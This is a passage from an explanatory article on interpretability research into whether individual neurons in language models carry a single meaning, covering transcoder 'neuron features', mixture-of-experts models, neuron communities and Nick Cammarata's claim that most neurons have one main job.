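Arora and colleagues then traced a task with an intermediate step, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, 257 neurons had an estimated effect above the cutoff. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a constant to see whether the answer changed as the descriptions implied. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. In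 most of 50 such questions, changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

This result is much better than the one Huang and colleagues got for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons had little or no effect of the kind described. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions, so the experiment reveals little about the other 234. Some of the chosen neurons also have a meaning that is broader than their group's label or different from it. One in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston.

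### Transcoder features that match single neurons

If neurons work this well, transcoders may succeed partly by copying them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for copied neurons in 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

A neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums of the layer's input, u and g, after passing g through a nonlinear function. When g is large and positive, the function hardly changes it, so the activation is about

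u·g = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²)/4.

The activation is therefore most positive when the input points along the sum of the two lists of weights, and most negative when it points along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, and give each its own encoder direction. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Unrelated directions in such large layers would have a cosine close to zero.

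Neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the features in the late layers of the Gemma models, with the highest share in the largest model. They accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations because they were active much more often than other features. Early layers had far fewer neuron features.

Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With 32,000 features each, about 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features each, only 22,000 appeared in both, compared with the layer's 20,480 units if each neuron counts as two.

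It isn't surprising that a transcoder copies neurons, because it is trained to imitate a layer made of them. A copy shows that the neuron contributes to the layer's output, but the neuron may still have more than one meaning.

The results for the other features are a bigger problem for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes to the input affect the layer and the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3 in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, while the other features alone scored about 0.05. The other features may therefore describe the text accurately without corresponding to steps in the model's computation. But the comparison covers only small changes, so those features could still matter when the input changes more.

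Transcoder features were clearly more consistent in meaning than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated test of how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on examples from the top of the activation range, but their scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores when examples came from the whole range. Zimmermann and colleagues had found something similar in image networks, where people's predictions became much less accurate for less extreme images.

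Neurons also failed to represent most specific word pairs. For each of 1,500 pairs, the researchers selected the neuron and the transcoder feature that best distinguished text with the pair from text without it. They then checked which example in a large collection of web text activated each one most strongly. The transcoder feature was responding to the intended pair in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none, even though the neurons had ranked a text with the pair above one without it 98.8% of the time on average.

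Suppose a neuron responds to all city names. It will separate "New York" from most other text, since most text contains no city, but "New York" may be only a small part of what activates it. (Because this check uses only the strongest example, it can't show whether the neuron also responds to the pair more weakly.)

Transcoders sometimes separate meanings that single neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active. The transcoder had features for "red" that each combined two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that some neurons really are polysemantic and that transcoders can help with them. They relied on automated scores throughout, with no human judgments of the features.

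### Models that use only some of their neurons

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts and the others stay inactive. This gives a model many more neurons without using them all at once. Each expert also receives a narrower range of tokens, so its neurons may be less likely to respond to unrelated things.

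In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this on 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they found the k neurons whose average activations differed most between tokens with and without the concept. They trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone, for values of k from 1 to 64. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, the concept isn't spread over many neurons.

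Single neurons in experts often did almost as well as larger groups, whereas ordinary models usually needed several neurons to reach similar scores. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time scored higher. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Parameter count doesn't seem to explain the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, since one with about 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion in total beat an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

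Two parts of the method favour mixture-of-experts models. The researchers tested every layer and every expert and reported the best score for each concept, which gave these models many more chances to score well. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

Like the test with word pairs, the classifier can miss that a neuron which identifies a concept accurately among the tested tokens also responds to many other things elsewhere. Herbst and colleagues therefore have good evidence that sparser models more often have one neuron that identifies a given concept, but weaker evidence that such neurons respond to nothing else. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some independent support in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its neurons responded to the intended word pair in 20.1% of cases, far more often than those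 of the ordinary models.

### Why a small circuit doesn't give each neuron one meaning

A circuit shows what a neuron does on the inputs that researchers used to find the circuit. Suppose a neuron responds to both plural nouns and chemical formulas. Arora and colleagues' agreement task uses sentences about parents and secretaries, which contain no formulas, so the neuron would behave exactly like a plural detector. It would belong in the circuit, and changing its activation would change the verb, but the experiment would not reveal its response to formulas.

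Superposition also allows small circuits. If most features are absent from any one input, a task involves only a few features and perhaps only a few neurons, even if each of those neurons also represents other features in other texts. The pentagon is an extreme case, since it has only two units for all five features, so no circuit can contain more than two.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, make the same objection about single weights and test it across ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. The rules held up reliably on new text for only 1.5% and 0.4% of the weights in two ordinary small models, compared with 15% and 9.6% in two models trained to have mostly zero weights. These percentages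 can't be applied directly to neurons, because a neuron has many weights and may be easier to describe than a single weight.

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead searched ten million ordinary prompts for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They then tested each group on new prompts. Removing the group had to change the prediction substantially, and removing almost all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction largely intact.

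One group of six neurons makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. The six are spread across six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total. When the researchers kept only these six and four others that rank among the most influential neurons for more than 20% of prompts, the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. Removing any one of the six then made hardly any difference, but removing all six badly disrupted the predictions.

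Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer for 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. For the other prompts, the relevant computations may be spread over too many neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups. Shilov and colleagues point out that one neuron may take part in several mechanisms, although each run of their search assigned it to only one group.

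These results suggest that neurons are more useful as parts of a causal explanation than earlier work had concluded. On the tasks tested so far, neurons can give circuits as small as those built from learned features, without the reconstruction errors that learned features introduce. The results give much less support to reading a neuron's meaning from its top examples, since Shabalin and Piotrowski again found that neurons look clearer at the top of their activation range than across all of it.

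### The claim that most neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata, who helped to lead the 2023 project that described GPT-2 XL's neurons with GPT-4, has gone further. In October 2026, at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published an essay arguing that most neurons do have one main meaning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes it at length. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% have two related jobs. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, similar to the two units that Shabalin and Piotrowski count for each neuron.)

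Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related patterns. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A well-known unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he reinterprets it as a detector of V shapes. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Such evidence can distinguish a shared feature from a mixture, because the description rules out some inputs as well as covering the known ones.

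The same article reports that Cammarata and modern AI tools found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% of neurons interpreted in 2023. The difference in standards of success matters more here than sampling error, which is typically only a few percentage points for 500 neurons. The 2023 project scored descriptions by how well they predicted activations, whereas a neuron with "one main meaning" can also have offshoots of that meaning and weaker activations that the description doesn't cover.

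Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar criticism. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also worries that researchers could understand a neuron's main role and still miss what it does in combination with other neurons.

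Researchers could help settle the first point by fixing a description before testing it on ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues cite a November study from Goodfire in which short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model predicted the neurons' strong activations. Weak activations are the harder test, because the neurons Shabalin and Piotrowski studied lost their clear meanings when they activated weakly.
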